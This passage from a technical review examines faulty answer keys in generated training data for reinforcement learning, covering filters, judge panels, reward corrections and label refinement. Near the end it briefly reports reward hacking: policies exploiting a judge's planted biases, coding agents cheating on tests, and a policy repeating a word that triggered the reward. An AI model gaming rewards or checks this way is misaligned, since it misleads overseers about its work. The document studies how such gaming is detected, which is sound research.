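Real filters also reject many good items. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document retrieval, a language model screened the extracted information and later the generated questions. Eight researchers judged 480 of these items, half of which the model had rejected. They found real faults in only 57.5% of the rejected information and 50.8% of the rejected questions. They also found faults in 6.7% of the accepted information and 10% of the accepted questions.

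A second filter may add little. *PADMÉ* (2026) tested two filters in sequence on 150 generated preference pairs, each labeled to show which of two attempts by an agent is better. Together the filters raised the share of correct labels from 73.3% to 84.6%. The first rejected 36 pairs, 14 of them correctly labeled. The second rejected 10, 8 of them correctly labeled, so it did no better than removing pairs at random.

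A filter can also be too lenient or too strict. *FALCON* (2026) compares four filters on generated questions paired with database queries. A language model with a filtering prompt kept 95.4% of the good examples but caught only 28.6% of the bad ones. The strictest filter caught every bad example but kept only 3.9% of the good ones. A reward model did best. It caught 71.4% of the bad examples and kept 92.8% of the good ones. If 8% of the examples were bad before filtering, about 2.6% of those it kept would be bad. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have had only about 14 bad examples, so the catch rates are rough.

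### Asking for a supporting passage

Requiring evidence for each answer is a direct way to catch invented details. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), a generator supplied one to three exact quotations from the document with each question and answer. The developers kept a pair only if a new answer derived from those quotations matched the original answer. LoCoMo's unsupported answer "Ferrari 488 GTB" would fail this check.

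*LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough check for long written answers. A program divides the document into chunks, and a model searches every chunk for sentences that support the answer. The model returns only sentence numbers, so it can't make up a quotation. It then judges whether each step of the answer follows from its evidence.

The team applied this check to about 1,000 samples from each of seven public training sets and found that 23.3% of the steps lacked support. Only 43.8% of the samples had support for every step. These rates don't apply to short answer keys, which have fewer steps that can fail. Two people also checked the results for 346 samples. The stricter reviewer found no problem or only a minor one with the support score in 89.6% of cases.

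The search takes about 100 model calls per sample, and the number grows with document length. Asking the generator for quotations takes far fewer calls, but then the generator determines which evidence the checker receives.

A genuine quotation can still support a wrong answer. In the earlier marathon example, Claude could have quoted evidence for the answer "two" without receiving the passage about the third marathon.

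### Answering again from the source

A different model can also answer each question from the source without seeing the answer key. *TRACE* (2026), which trains search agents on generated questions, discards a pair unless an independently derived answer matches the key. This check can catch miscounts, false answers and some ambiguous questions.

What the second model reads matters as much as which model it is. To find the third marathon, it would need to read the full conversation instead of Claude's 20 memories. The conversation is long, but the model could read it once for many questions.

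A cheaper method scores the stored answer instead of writing a new one. *ScIRGen* (2025), which generates questions about scientific material, filters answers by the probabilities that an open model assigns to them when given the question and the document. This avoids paying for a commercial model. In a test on 100 samples labelled by people, 95% of the answers the filter accepted were correct, almost ten percentage points more than without it.

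If a second model's answer differs from the one in the pair, either could be wrong, because the question may have been too hard for the second model. If the answers match, that is only weak evidence that they are correct when both models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Answering without the source

Testing a model without the source document exposes questions it can answer from general knowledge. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) had a model answer each generated question twice, once with the document and once from memory. A judge scored both answers against a rubric. The team kept a question only if the answer with the document met at least 60% of the rubric, the answer from memory met at most 30%, and the gap between them was at least 40 percentage points.

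This check rejected 32.5% of the generated samples. The team also changed names and numbers in the documents before writing the questions. In one case, a model that had answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory scored almost zero after the changes.

The team ran supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 checked samples and, separately, on 3,000 unchecked ones. The model trained on checked samples solved 19.17% of the tasks in CL-bench, a test of learning from long documents, and the other solved 17.75%. The difference is about 27 of 1,899 tasks, which could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether checking would help with reinforcement learning.

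*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) also removes questions that the model can answer without the document. For each remaining question, it then adds irrelevant documents and checks the answer again to test whether the question still works in a longer text.

Having models try questions without the source is a very poor test of whether the keys are correct, and dropping the questions they answer correctly can raise the share of wrong keys. A model without the source will rarely match a wrong key, so pairs with wrong keys usually pass. For *RECON*, a benchmark for agent memory, Arya (2026) had three models try 1,604 questions without the source and flagged the 11.8% that at least two of them answered correctly. If a set with 8% wrong keys lost 11.8% of its pairs this way, and all of those had correct keys, the share of wrong keys would rise to 9.1%. Developers therefore also need a check that tests the key.

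### Finding other valid answers

To find incomplete keys, a developer can ask several models for every answer the source supports, or have them answer each question repeatedly and compare the answers. In *A²Search*, Zhang and colleagues used the second method and found additional answers for 19% of their questions. This took about 3.99 million attempts, or 80 per question. After they removed duplicates and answers that matched the key, four commercial models checked the evidence for the remaining 208,829 candidates, making about 835,000 judgments. Only 9.4% passed.

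The procedure wasn't designed to find wrong keys. If a model never matched the key in its 16 attempts, the team assumed the question was too hard for it and discarded all its answers. For 13.2% of the questions, no attempt by any model matched the key, so the team found no alternatives for these questions, which are also the most likely to have wrong keys.

Checks that require fewer resources can miss most ambiguous questions. *FALCON* reports a human review of 100 examples from its final data. The published rates imply that the system correctly handled only two of seven ambiguous examples, though it raised one false alarm. The paper favors missing ambiguous questions over raising false alarms because a false alarm would have added a wrong alternative to the data.

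*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a filter that prioritized catching ambiguous questions over keeping clear ones. It caught most of the ambiguous questions but also removed some clear ones. A person who checked 100 question pairs that the filter would have kept found only two ambiguous ones.

A developer who finds a second valid answer can keep the question usable by adding that answer to the key. Zhu and Kang also used a list of valid answers to find supposedly wrong keys that were actually correct. Rewriting the question is better when unclear wording, such as "last month", creates the alternative answers.

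### Computing dates and numbers

Code can prevent many of the errors that language models make with dates and totals. For the earlier wedding question, a model could extract the phrase "the day before yesterday" and the date of the session. A program would then subtract two days from that date and compare the result with the answer key. This takes almost no compute, but someone has to write rules for the different date expressions.

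Six of the eight wrong answers in MemBuilder's sample involved dates or times. Correcting all six would cut the error rate from 8% to 2%. Code alone probably couldn't correct them all, because some of the questions were ambiguous and a program can't determine what a user meant by "last month".

Arya used code to create whole cases, including the events, the links between them and the answers. A language model then turned the events into long case files, and another program checked the dates and names in the files against the original records. This check addresses the risk in Ledger-QA that the text and the records disagree.

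Even so, when people answered 200 of the questions without seeing the keys, the majority answer among three readers matched the key only 86.3% of the time. The readers flagged 13.2% of the questions as ambiguous, mostly those about what would follow if an earlier fact changed or proved invalid. The other 13.7% of keys weren't necessarily wrong, since readers can miss things in case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Still, a question can have more than one reasonable interpretation even when the code is correct.

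### Why agreeing models can all be wrong

Developers often combine several models into one check. *SciLENS* (2026) kept a generated pair only if four models, drawn at random from a pool of twenty, all judged the answer correct and unique. If each model independently caught 80% of wrong answers, all four would miss only 0.16% of them. But if every model in the pool accepted the same 10% of wrong answers, at least that 10% would pass, however many models checked them.

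Gupta and Joshi cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which found that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent judges. The nine models, from seven families, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

The models tended to fail on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The formula used earlier for clustered errors gives the number of effective votes:

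9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

An average over the nine judges is therefore about as noisy as an average over 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise that number to at most about 2.6.

Unanimous decisions were also less reliable than they appeared. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. Using only the best model from each of the seven families didn't help, because those seven models gave only 1.93 effective votes.

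Some of those 29 answers may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. None of these tasks involved checking keys against a long text, so the exact numbers may differ for that task.

Newer and more accurate models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only 1.41 effective votes. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for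 the three frontier models alone.

The generator has the same weakness as the judges, so a match between its answer key and a second model's answer is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent answers. As a result, a check can catch only 40% of wrong keys.

Requiring every model to approve a pair also removes more good pairs. If four models each independently reject 10% of the good pairs, together they discard 34%. Another model's vote may help less than a different kind of evidence, such as the full conversation, a date calculated by code or the result of running a program.

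### Questions the policy never gets right

The policy's own answers can also point to bad pairs. If all eight rollouts for the train question end on 3 hours and the key is "2 hours", the key deserves a second look. Eight different answers are weaker evidence against the key, because the question may just be hard. Developers often run these attempts anyway to measure difficulty, so the extra cost is mainly in examining the mismatches. (Training methods can also replace suspect keys automatically.)

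This check misses mistakes that the policy shares with the generator, because the policy's answer then matches the wrong key.

The best test of this approach comes from programming. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. Each task gives the policy a problem description and rewards it only if its solution passes hidden tests. Some tests reject correct solutions. These tests are most like incomplete keys, because they always accept the original programmer's solution.

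The team used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for test conditions that might reject a correct solution. When either model flagged one, coding agents wrote an alternative solution that followed the task description and ran the tests on it. The team counted a task as faulty only if its tests rejected such a solution and the model that wrote it judged the solution reasonable. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were faulty. The team repaired 184 tasks, mostly by adding the missing requirement to the description, and removed the faulty tasks it couldn't repair.

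Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty. The team had the policy, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempt a sample of 512 original tasks eight times each. Of the 77 tasks it never solved, 74% had unrepaired tests that rejected correct solutions, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

Dropping the unsolved tasks isn't enough, because those tasks hardly affect training. When every rollout earns 0, every advantage is 0. In three GRPO runs on the original tasks, never-solved faulty tasks supplied only 0.9% of the groups that produced a learning signal, while faulty tasks that the policy sometimes solved supplied 19.5%. A filter based on how often the policy succeeds doesn't remove these sometimes-solved faulty tasks.

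One such task asked for a warning about an outdated type of input but didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the original software. In one group of eight rollouts, all eight added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence earned a reward. Four others failed only because of the wording, so the update reinforced recalling that particular sentence.

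The team then trained the Qwen model on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. For the filtered set, the team replaced the never-solved tasks with others that the policy sometimes solved. The audited set matched the original in size and difficulty. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
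| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Filtered by success rate | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Auditing raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original tasks. Filtering by success rate gave no overall gain, and 19.9% of the groups with a learning signal still came from faulty tasks. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the previously accepted wrong solutions had no detectable effect on either benchmark.

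The evidence for auditing is fairly good, since every run on the audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any run on the original tasks. The evidence against the simple filter is weaker because it depends on one poor run. Without that run, training on the filtered set would have produced a larger gain than training on the original set. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that the policy could learn to solve, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing faulty tests.

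Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspected test conditions without knowing the verdicts. Both judged that the condition went beyond the description in all eight cases from tasks the policy never solved, but in only 25 of the 37 cases from tasks it sometimes solved. Faulty tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups with a learning signal, or 12.2% if only verdicts that both models confirmed are counted. A closer look at 79 tasks that had passed the audit found two more faulty ones.

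The results don't apply directly to generated answer keys, because people wrote these tasks and 28% of the original sample was faulty, compared with 8% wrong keys in MemBuilder's sample. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, more than 200 times the cost of writing a pair in MemBuilder. A single assessment by GPT-6.1 Sol, made without running code, matched the final verdict on 95% of the tasks. A much cheaper audit might therefore work nearly as well, but nobody has tested its effect on training.

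### Hard questions that filters remove

Filters that keep a pair only when a model's answer matches the key can discard hard questions along with bad ones. Suppose 20% of the questions are hard, and the model matches the key on 60% of the hard ones and 95% of the others. Even if every key were correct, this filter would cut the share of hard questions from 20% to 13.6%.

*REDSearcher* (2026) uses a more lenient rule. It keeps a question if at least one of several attempts by a strong search agent matches the answer key, then checks whether other answers would also fit. This discards fewer hard questions, but one lucky or mistaken match is enough for a wrong key to pass.

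*KARL* (2026), which also trains search agents, removes questions that a model answers correctly in all or none of its attempts. The paper acknowledges that a question with no correct attempts may have a wrong answer key, be impossible or be too hard for the model. Another model then checks the remaining questions for ambiguity and wrong keys. This check matters because the remaining questions are the ones that produce a learning signal.

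Questions that are too hard at first can still be useful later. In SWE-Gym, the policy earned rewards on 7.6% of its training attempts at previously unsolved tasks that had passed the audit, compared with 0.8% for those the audit found faulty. Removing every unsolved task would have removed the useful ones too.

Long answers have a similar problem, because a judge has more chances to reject a valid step. In *LongForge*, the model and the human auditor agreed on about 93% of individual steps. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all six steps of a typical answer only 64% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore required every step to pass in answers of one or two steps, but only 75% of steps in answers of six or more.

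They also sent rejected answers back to the generator up to three times, with an explanation of the fault, and 99.2% of the pairs eventually passed. Repair can save hard questions, but it also gives wrong answers more chances to pass the same judge. This is a good reason to check repaired pairs separately.

Strict filtering can also require many model calls when generation takes many steps. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) started with 20,000 candidate questions and kept 6,588. The process took 115,184 calls to a strong model, or about 17 for every question kept.

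### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct way to estimate how many errors remain is to have people check a sample of the pairs. The sample has to be random and should come from the pairs left after filtering, because the policy will train on those.

A random sample of 100 pairs can contain no errors even if 3% of the answer keys in the full set are wrong. This would happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a sample with no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3% at the usual 95% level. To lower that limit to 1%, developers would need to check about 300 pairs and find no errors. The chain-of-thought study found two ambiguous cases among 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 7.0% for the share of ambiguous cases.

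Sampling by question type shows where the errors are, but a small sample gives only a rough error rate for each type. MemBuilder's sample had about 20 time questions. If six of them had wrong answer keys, the error rate for that type could be from about 15% to 52%. If 30 out of 100 had wrong keys, the range would narrow to about 22% to 40%.

The developer then has to weight the error rate for each type by that type's share of the full set. Suppose an audit finds 30 wrong keys among 100 time questions and three among 100 others. If time questions make up a fifth of the set, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3%, or 8.4%. Combining the two samples without weighting would give 16.5%.

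At least two people should answer each question independently from the full source before they see the answer key. If they see the key first, a plausible answer may influence them, and they may not look for information it omits. A third reader can settle disagreements, but the developer should still report how often the first two disagreed.

Checking a smaller sample of the rejected pairs is also useful. If most are good and many are of one type, the developer can relax the filter for that type or repair the questions instead of discarding them.

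## Can the training method tolerate or repair wrong keys?

Any filter lets some wrong keys through, so researchers have also looked for training methods that tolerate or repair them. Some methods adjust the reward to allow for checker errors without changing the keys. This helps with random errors but has failed on wrong keys. Replacing suspect keys during training has worked better, though the gains depend heavily on the settings.

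### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Let FPR be the share of wrong outputs that the checker rewards, and FNR the share of right outputs that it rejects. A right output then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is 1 − FPR − FNR, which is Youden's index J. Subtracting FPR from every reward and dividing by J brings the two averages back to 1 and 0:

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR) / J

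Here r̃ is the reward from the checker and r̂ is the corrected reward.

If FPR is 10% and FNR is 20%, J is 0.7. An accepted output gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, about −0.14. The checker accepts 80% of right outputs, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1. It accepts 10% of wrong outputs, so their average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.

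*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) both apply this kind of correction to RLVR. The second paper also proposes a "forward" correction that needs only the FNR. A simple way to do this is to give each accepted output a weight of FNR and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − FNR). Right outputs then average 0 whatever the FPR, and wrong ones average less than 0 as long as J is positive. In the example, right outputs average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7.

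GRPO would cancel the first correction, because shifting and scaling all the rewards leaves its advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without checker errors. PPO doesn't normalise rewards within a group, and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses the corrected reward in PPO directly. Its checker is a vision-based judge of whether an agent has completed its task on a computer.

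Under Dr. GRPO, the correction only divides each advantage by J, because subtracting the mean already removes the FPR term. With a J of 0.7, every advantage grows by 43%, but none changes sign. The larger advantages matter mainly because training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Checker errors weaken the reward relative to that penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this lowers the accuracy at which training settles. Dividing by J restores the reward's strength relative to the penalty.

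### What the correction achieves

With random errors at the rates in the example, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.33% to 69.40%, and the correction raised it to 71.17%. The same correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.84% to 71.04%, above the 65.69% it reached when trained without errors. Removing a bias can't explain a better score than error-free training gives, so the larger updates probably helped this model independently.

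El Mansouri and colleagues also used real reward models as checkers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of GSM8K's training problems and altered numbers in half of the correct answers, which gave 747 right and 747 wrong examples. By their bound, the estimate of J could be off by about 18% for one reward model and 23% for the other. The correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming.

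The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in the two comparisons with real reward models, but differences between runs could account for much of that. Under ordinary GRPO, the team also tried correcting the reward without changing the divisor, which leaves every advantage as it was and shouldn't affect the score. The score still moved by −3.7 and +0.8 points in the same two comparisons.

Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the method of Cai and colleagues scored an average of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. During training, a small language model rechecked about 10% of the rejected outputs to estimate the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. With real checkers, the two corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

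### Why wrong keys defeat it

The correction assumes that error rates are the same for every question and that a developer can estimate them. Wrong keys violate the first assumption, and according to Zhang, the errors of real checkers do too.

In the earlier case, 8% of the questions resemble the train question with the key "2 hours". J was −0.67 for each of those questions but averaged 0.87 across all questions. Dividing by 0.87 raises the advantage of each 2-hour rollout under Dr. GRPO from +0.75 to about +0.87 and lowers that of each 3-hour rollout from −0.25 to about −0.29, so the correction makes the harmful update slightly stronger. To reverse the update, the developer would need the J for that one question, and anyone who knew that it was negative would also know that the key was wrong.

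Using separate rates for each type of question, which El Mansouri and colleagues leave for future work, wouldn't solve this. Suppose 30% of time questions and 2.5% of other questions have wrong keys that no rollout matches. J is then 0.7 for time questions and 0.975 for the rest. Dividing by these values enlarges the updates on time questions by 43% and the others by only 3%, so training would put extra weight on the least reliable keys. This would increase the effect of the right keys among them, but also of any wrong keys that rollouts began to match.

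### Five methods tested on wrong keys

Zhu and Kang tested whether better algorithms can make up for wrong keys. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes. They compared plain GRPO with five alternatives.

| Method | Main change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Doesn't divide by the standard deviation |
| TIS | Corrects for differences between the systems that generate rollouts and update the policy, and drops groups with equal rewards |
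| DAPO | Drops groups with equal rewards and lets probabilities rise further than they can fall in one update |
| SAPO | Adapts the clipping limits during training |
| PGFC | Applies the forward correction of Cai and colleagues |

All five methods ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct keys. None beat plain GRPO on the same wrong keys by more than two points on every test, and none solved more problems when the models had several attempts. On AIME, the five methods and plain GRPO with wrong keys showed signs of collapse after about 400 steps, while the model trained on correct keys kept improving. Zhu and Kang gave PGFC the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know, so its failure wasn't due to a bad estimate.

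Dropping groups with equal rewards is little defence, because it removes only the wrong keys that have no direct effect on the update anyway.

The forward correction did no better on BIRD's human errors. Zhu and Kang set its error rate to 62%, the share of items that needed correction, and trained the same five large models. The models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than when trained on corrected items, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points lower for plain GRPO. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with the forward correction than without it.

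This is strong evidence against relying on these methods when half the keys are wrong, but weaker evidence when only 8% are. Plain GRPO lost only about 1.5 points at an error rate of 10%, so a method that recovered half of that loss would gain less than a point, which tests of this size couldn't detect.

### Online Label Refinement

Yang and colleagues change the keys instead of the rewards. Their method, Online Label Refinement, relies on early correctness coherence, the early improvement on mislabelled questions that comes from training on correctly labelled ones. If more and more rollouts agree on one answer, that answer is probably right, whatever the key says. The method works as follows:

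1. In every epoch, find the most common answer among the eight rollouts for each question, and record it with its share of the rollouts.
2. For the first five epochs, score the rollouts against the original key.
3. From the sixth epoch, fit a straight line to the recorded shares.
4. If the line rises by more than 0.05 per epoch, and the current majority answer is also the one that has won most often so far, use that answer as the key for this epoch. Otherwise use the original key.

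The train question has the wrong key "2 hours". If "3 hours" were the most common answer in each of the first six epochs, given by 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 of the eight rollouts, the fitted line would rise by about 0.08 per epoch, so "3 hours" would become the key. The six rollouts that match it would then each get an advantage of +0.58, whereas the original key would have given them a negative one.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the keys with wrong ones. Inactive wrong keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, and active ones were wrong answers it had just produced. The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 24.8.

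| Wrong keys | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With half the keys unusable, refinement raised the average from 36.1 to 44.9, about the same as with only 10% unusable. It also helped in every other condition, and it takes almost no extra compute because training needs the rollouts anyway. With active wrong keys, however, the gain was 5.8 points at an error rate of 10%, 1.7 at 30% and 6.4 at 50%. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between runs are fairly large.

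With half the keys wrong and active, majority answers that met both conditions for replacing a key were right more than 90% of the time. Dropping either condition cut that accuracy by about 20 percentage points and lowered the average score from 41.9 to about 37.

The gains also depend on the settings. With active wrong keys, changing the required slope from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the average from 41.9 to 35.4, which is no better than plain GRPO. Raising it to 0.075 gave 36.8, and waiting six epochs before replacing keys gave 37.1. With inactive wrong keys, the same two slopes still gave gains of 3 to 4 points. A developer with a new dataset wouldn't know the best settings in advance, so the gains at neighbouring settings are probably a better guide than the gains at the best ones.

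Results with other models point the same way. With half the keys wrong, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 1.2 points on mathematics when the wrong keys were active and 0.3 when they were inactive. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.1 and 0.7 points. Qwen3-8B-Base improved more on three tests outside mathematics, averaging 53.6 with active wrong keys, up from 46.4. Training the original model on 4,000 problems instead of 800 still gave gains of 3.6 and 5.6 points, so the method doesn't depend on a very small training set.

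### When refinement fails

The majority answer can be wrong. If seven of eight rollouts make the same miscount as the generator, the majority answer matches the wrong key and refinement leaves it in place. If the key is right but the policy is becoming more confident in a mistake, refinement replaces the right key with a wrong one.

This risk grows as the original keys get better. Suppose 80 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and refinement replaces 400 keys at random, including 32 of the wrong ones. That leaves 48 wrong keys, so the total falls to 68 if 5% of the 400 majority answers are wrong, but rises to 88 if 10% are. Refinement therefore reduces errors only if its majority answers are wrong less often than the keys they replace. Yang and colleagues' selected answers seem to have met this standard when 50% of the original keys were wrong, but it is easy to meet at that error rate. The gain at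 10% suggests that refinement can also help with much better keys, but it comes from a single comparison for each kind of wrong key.

Some wrong keys also go undetected because the policy already answers those questions correctly most of the time. If seven of the eight rollouts end on 3 hours in every epoch, the majority's share never rises, and the key "2 hours" stays in use. Whenever the eighth rollout ends on 2 hours, it gets an advantage of +2.65.

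Open-ended answers are harder to tally. A program can count how many rollouts end on "3 hours", but eight summaries or explanations will all be worded differently. A judge could group answers with the same meaning, but that would add another source of error. For a system like MemBuilder, the developer could compare the short answers that the answering model gives from each of the eight memories. But MemBuilder trained for only five epochs, so with Yang and colleagues' settings, training would have ended before refinement replaced any keys.

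### Rewarding the majority answer

A developer can also drop the keys and reward every rollout whose answer matches the majority, as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does. This prevents wrong keys from affecting training but also gives up the benefit of correct ones.

Rewarding answers that match the majority can work better than the majority's accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the rewards were. This can happen because wrong answers to a hard question tend to be scattered. If three of eight rollouts agree on one wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers, the majority answer is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are still correctly 0. In that study, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, but the figure is hard to interpret because there is evidence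 that this model had seen such tests before.

The three false rewards still push the policy towards its existing mistake. Without outside correction, training tends to make each question's most common answer more common, whether it is right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, again with a rising reward. A study of several rewards that come only from the policy found that all of them led to collapse on large training sets, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

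Yang and colleagues compared TTRL with training on wrong keys in the same setting as before. TTRL, which abandons the keys, averaged 36.9 on the mathematics tests. This was slightly better than plain GRPO with half the keys wrong (35.5 to 36.1) but worse than plain GRPO with 10% wrong (38.2 to 44.5). Refinement, which keeps most of the original keys, scored higher than TTRL even with half the keys wrong (41.9 to 44.9). On the tests outside mathematics, however, TTRL beat refinement by 57.7 to 53.9 when the wrong keys were active.

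A few trusted answers can make a large difference to majority voting. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. An unreliable outside check can also help: using a tool to weight votes improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, even though the tool's approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Using the same tool to discard votes made results worse.

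### Checking progress against verified answers

The training reward can't show that a policy is learning from wrong keys, and other figures in the training log are of limited use. In Zhu and Kang's run with only wrong keys, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, averaged 9% lower than with correct keys. But entropy also falls in healthy runs, and Gupta and Joshi advise against using it as a sign of health.

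They recommend tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward. In one run they cite, the reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from true accuracy near step 450. In another, which used a rule that checked only part of what mattered, the two diverged from about step 250. Checking the trusted reward every 50 steps would have revealed either problem well before the end of a long run.

For generated pairs, the most informative test set would come from the same generator. One untested suggestion is that a developer could hold back 200 pairs, have people correct the keys, and score the policy against both the original and corrected versions. If 8% of the original keys are wrong and the policy is right on 90% of the questions without ever matching a wrong key, it should score about 83% against the original keys. If that score climbs towards 90% or above while accuracy against the corrected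 keys stays the same, the policy is matching the generator's errors. Counting how many of the 16 wrong keys the policy matches would measure this more directly.

A set of this size is large enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a small loss. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points with 200 questions and 2.5 points with 1,000. Neither number of questions is enough to detect a 1.5-point loss reliably, although comparing two policies on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat.

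Many more trusted answers are needed if they are used in training as well as in testing. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth step, policies that had stopped improving began to learn again, but slowly. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policies kept writing the word that triggered the reward.

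### Reading rewarded outputs and withdrawing keys

A test score can show that something is wrong but not which keys are responsible. To find those keys, someone has to read outputs that earned high rewards and compare them with the source. The best place to start is probably the groups in which a single rollout matched the key and the others agreed on a different answer, because these matches get the largest advantages. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a hard question that the policy has only just begun to solve, so the reader has to check the source to tell which it is.

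The evidence that reading outputs helps comes from studies of reward hacking, not of wrong keys. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an auditing agent that didn't know about the judge's planted biases flagged all six runs that had exploited them. In another study, comparing ten attempts raised a language model's F1 score for detecting cheating by coding agents from 0.45 to 0.63, but its scores ranged from only 0 to 0.4 on cheats that depended on the meaning of the code. Outputs that match a plausible wrong key should be at least as hard to find, because they look like honest work.

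The checks need repeating because a checker's errors can change as the policy improves. In a test of a checker that worked without stored answers, the share of wrong outputs it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

Withdrawing a suspect key is safer than replacing it, because a mistaken withdrawal loses only one question. Errors may also be concentrated in so few keys that withdrawing or repairing those would make a difference. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's programming experiment, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs but did little to improve the policy's ability.

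However, an automatic rule for withdrawing keys can make training results much worse. Yang and colleagues tried a standard rule from supervised classification that favours examples with a low training loss, on the assumption that they are correctly labelled. With half the keys wrong and active, the average fell to 18.1, compared with 34.8 when they selected questions at random. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means that every rollout earned the same reward, so the rule kept the questions that the policy could learn least from.

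Withdrawing a wrong key also can't undo the policy updates it has already affected. If a developer of a system like MemBuilder withdraws a key after two of the five epochs, training has already used it in 16 of its 40 gradings. Correctly keyed questions may repair the damage over time. If the verified test shows that they haven't, the developer can return to a copy of the policy saved before the decline and continue training without the suspect keys.
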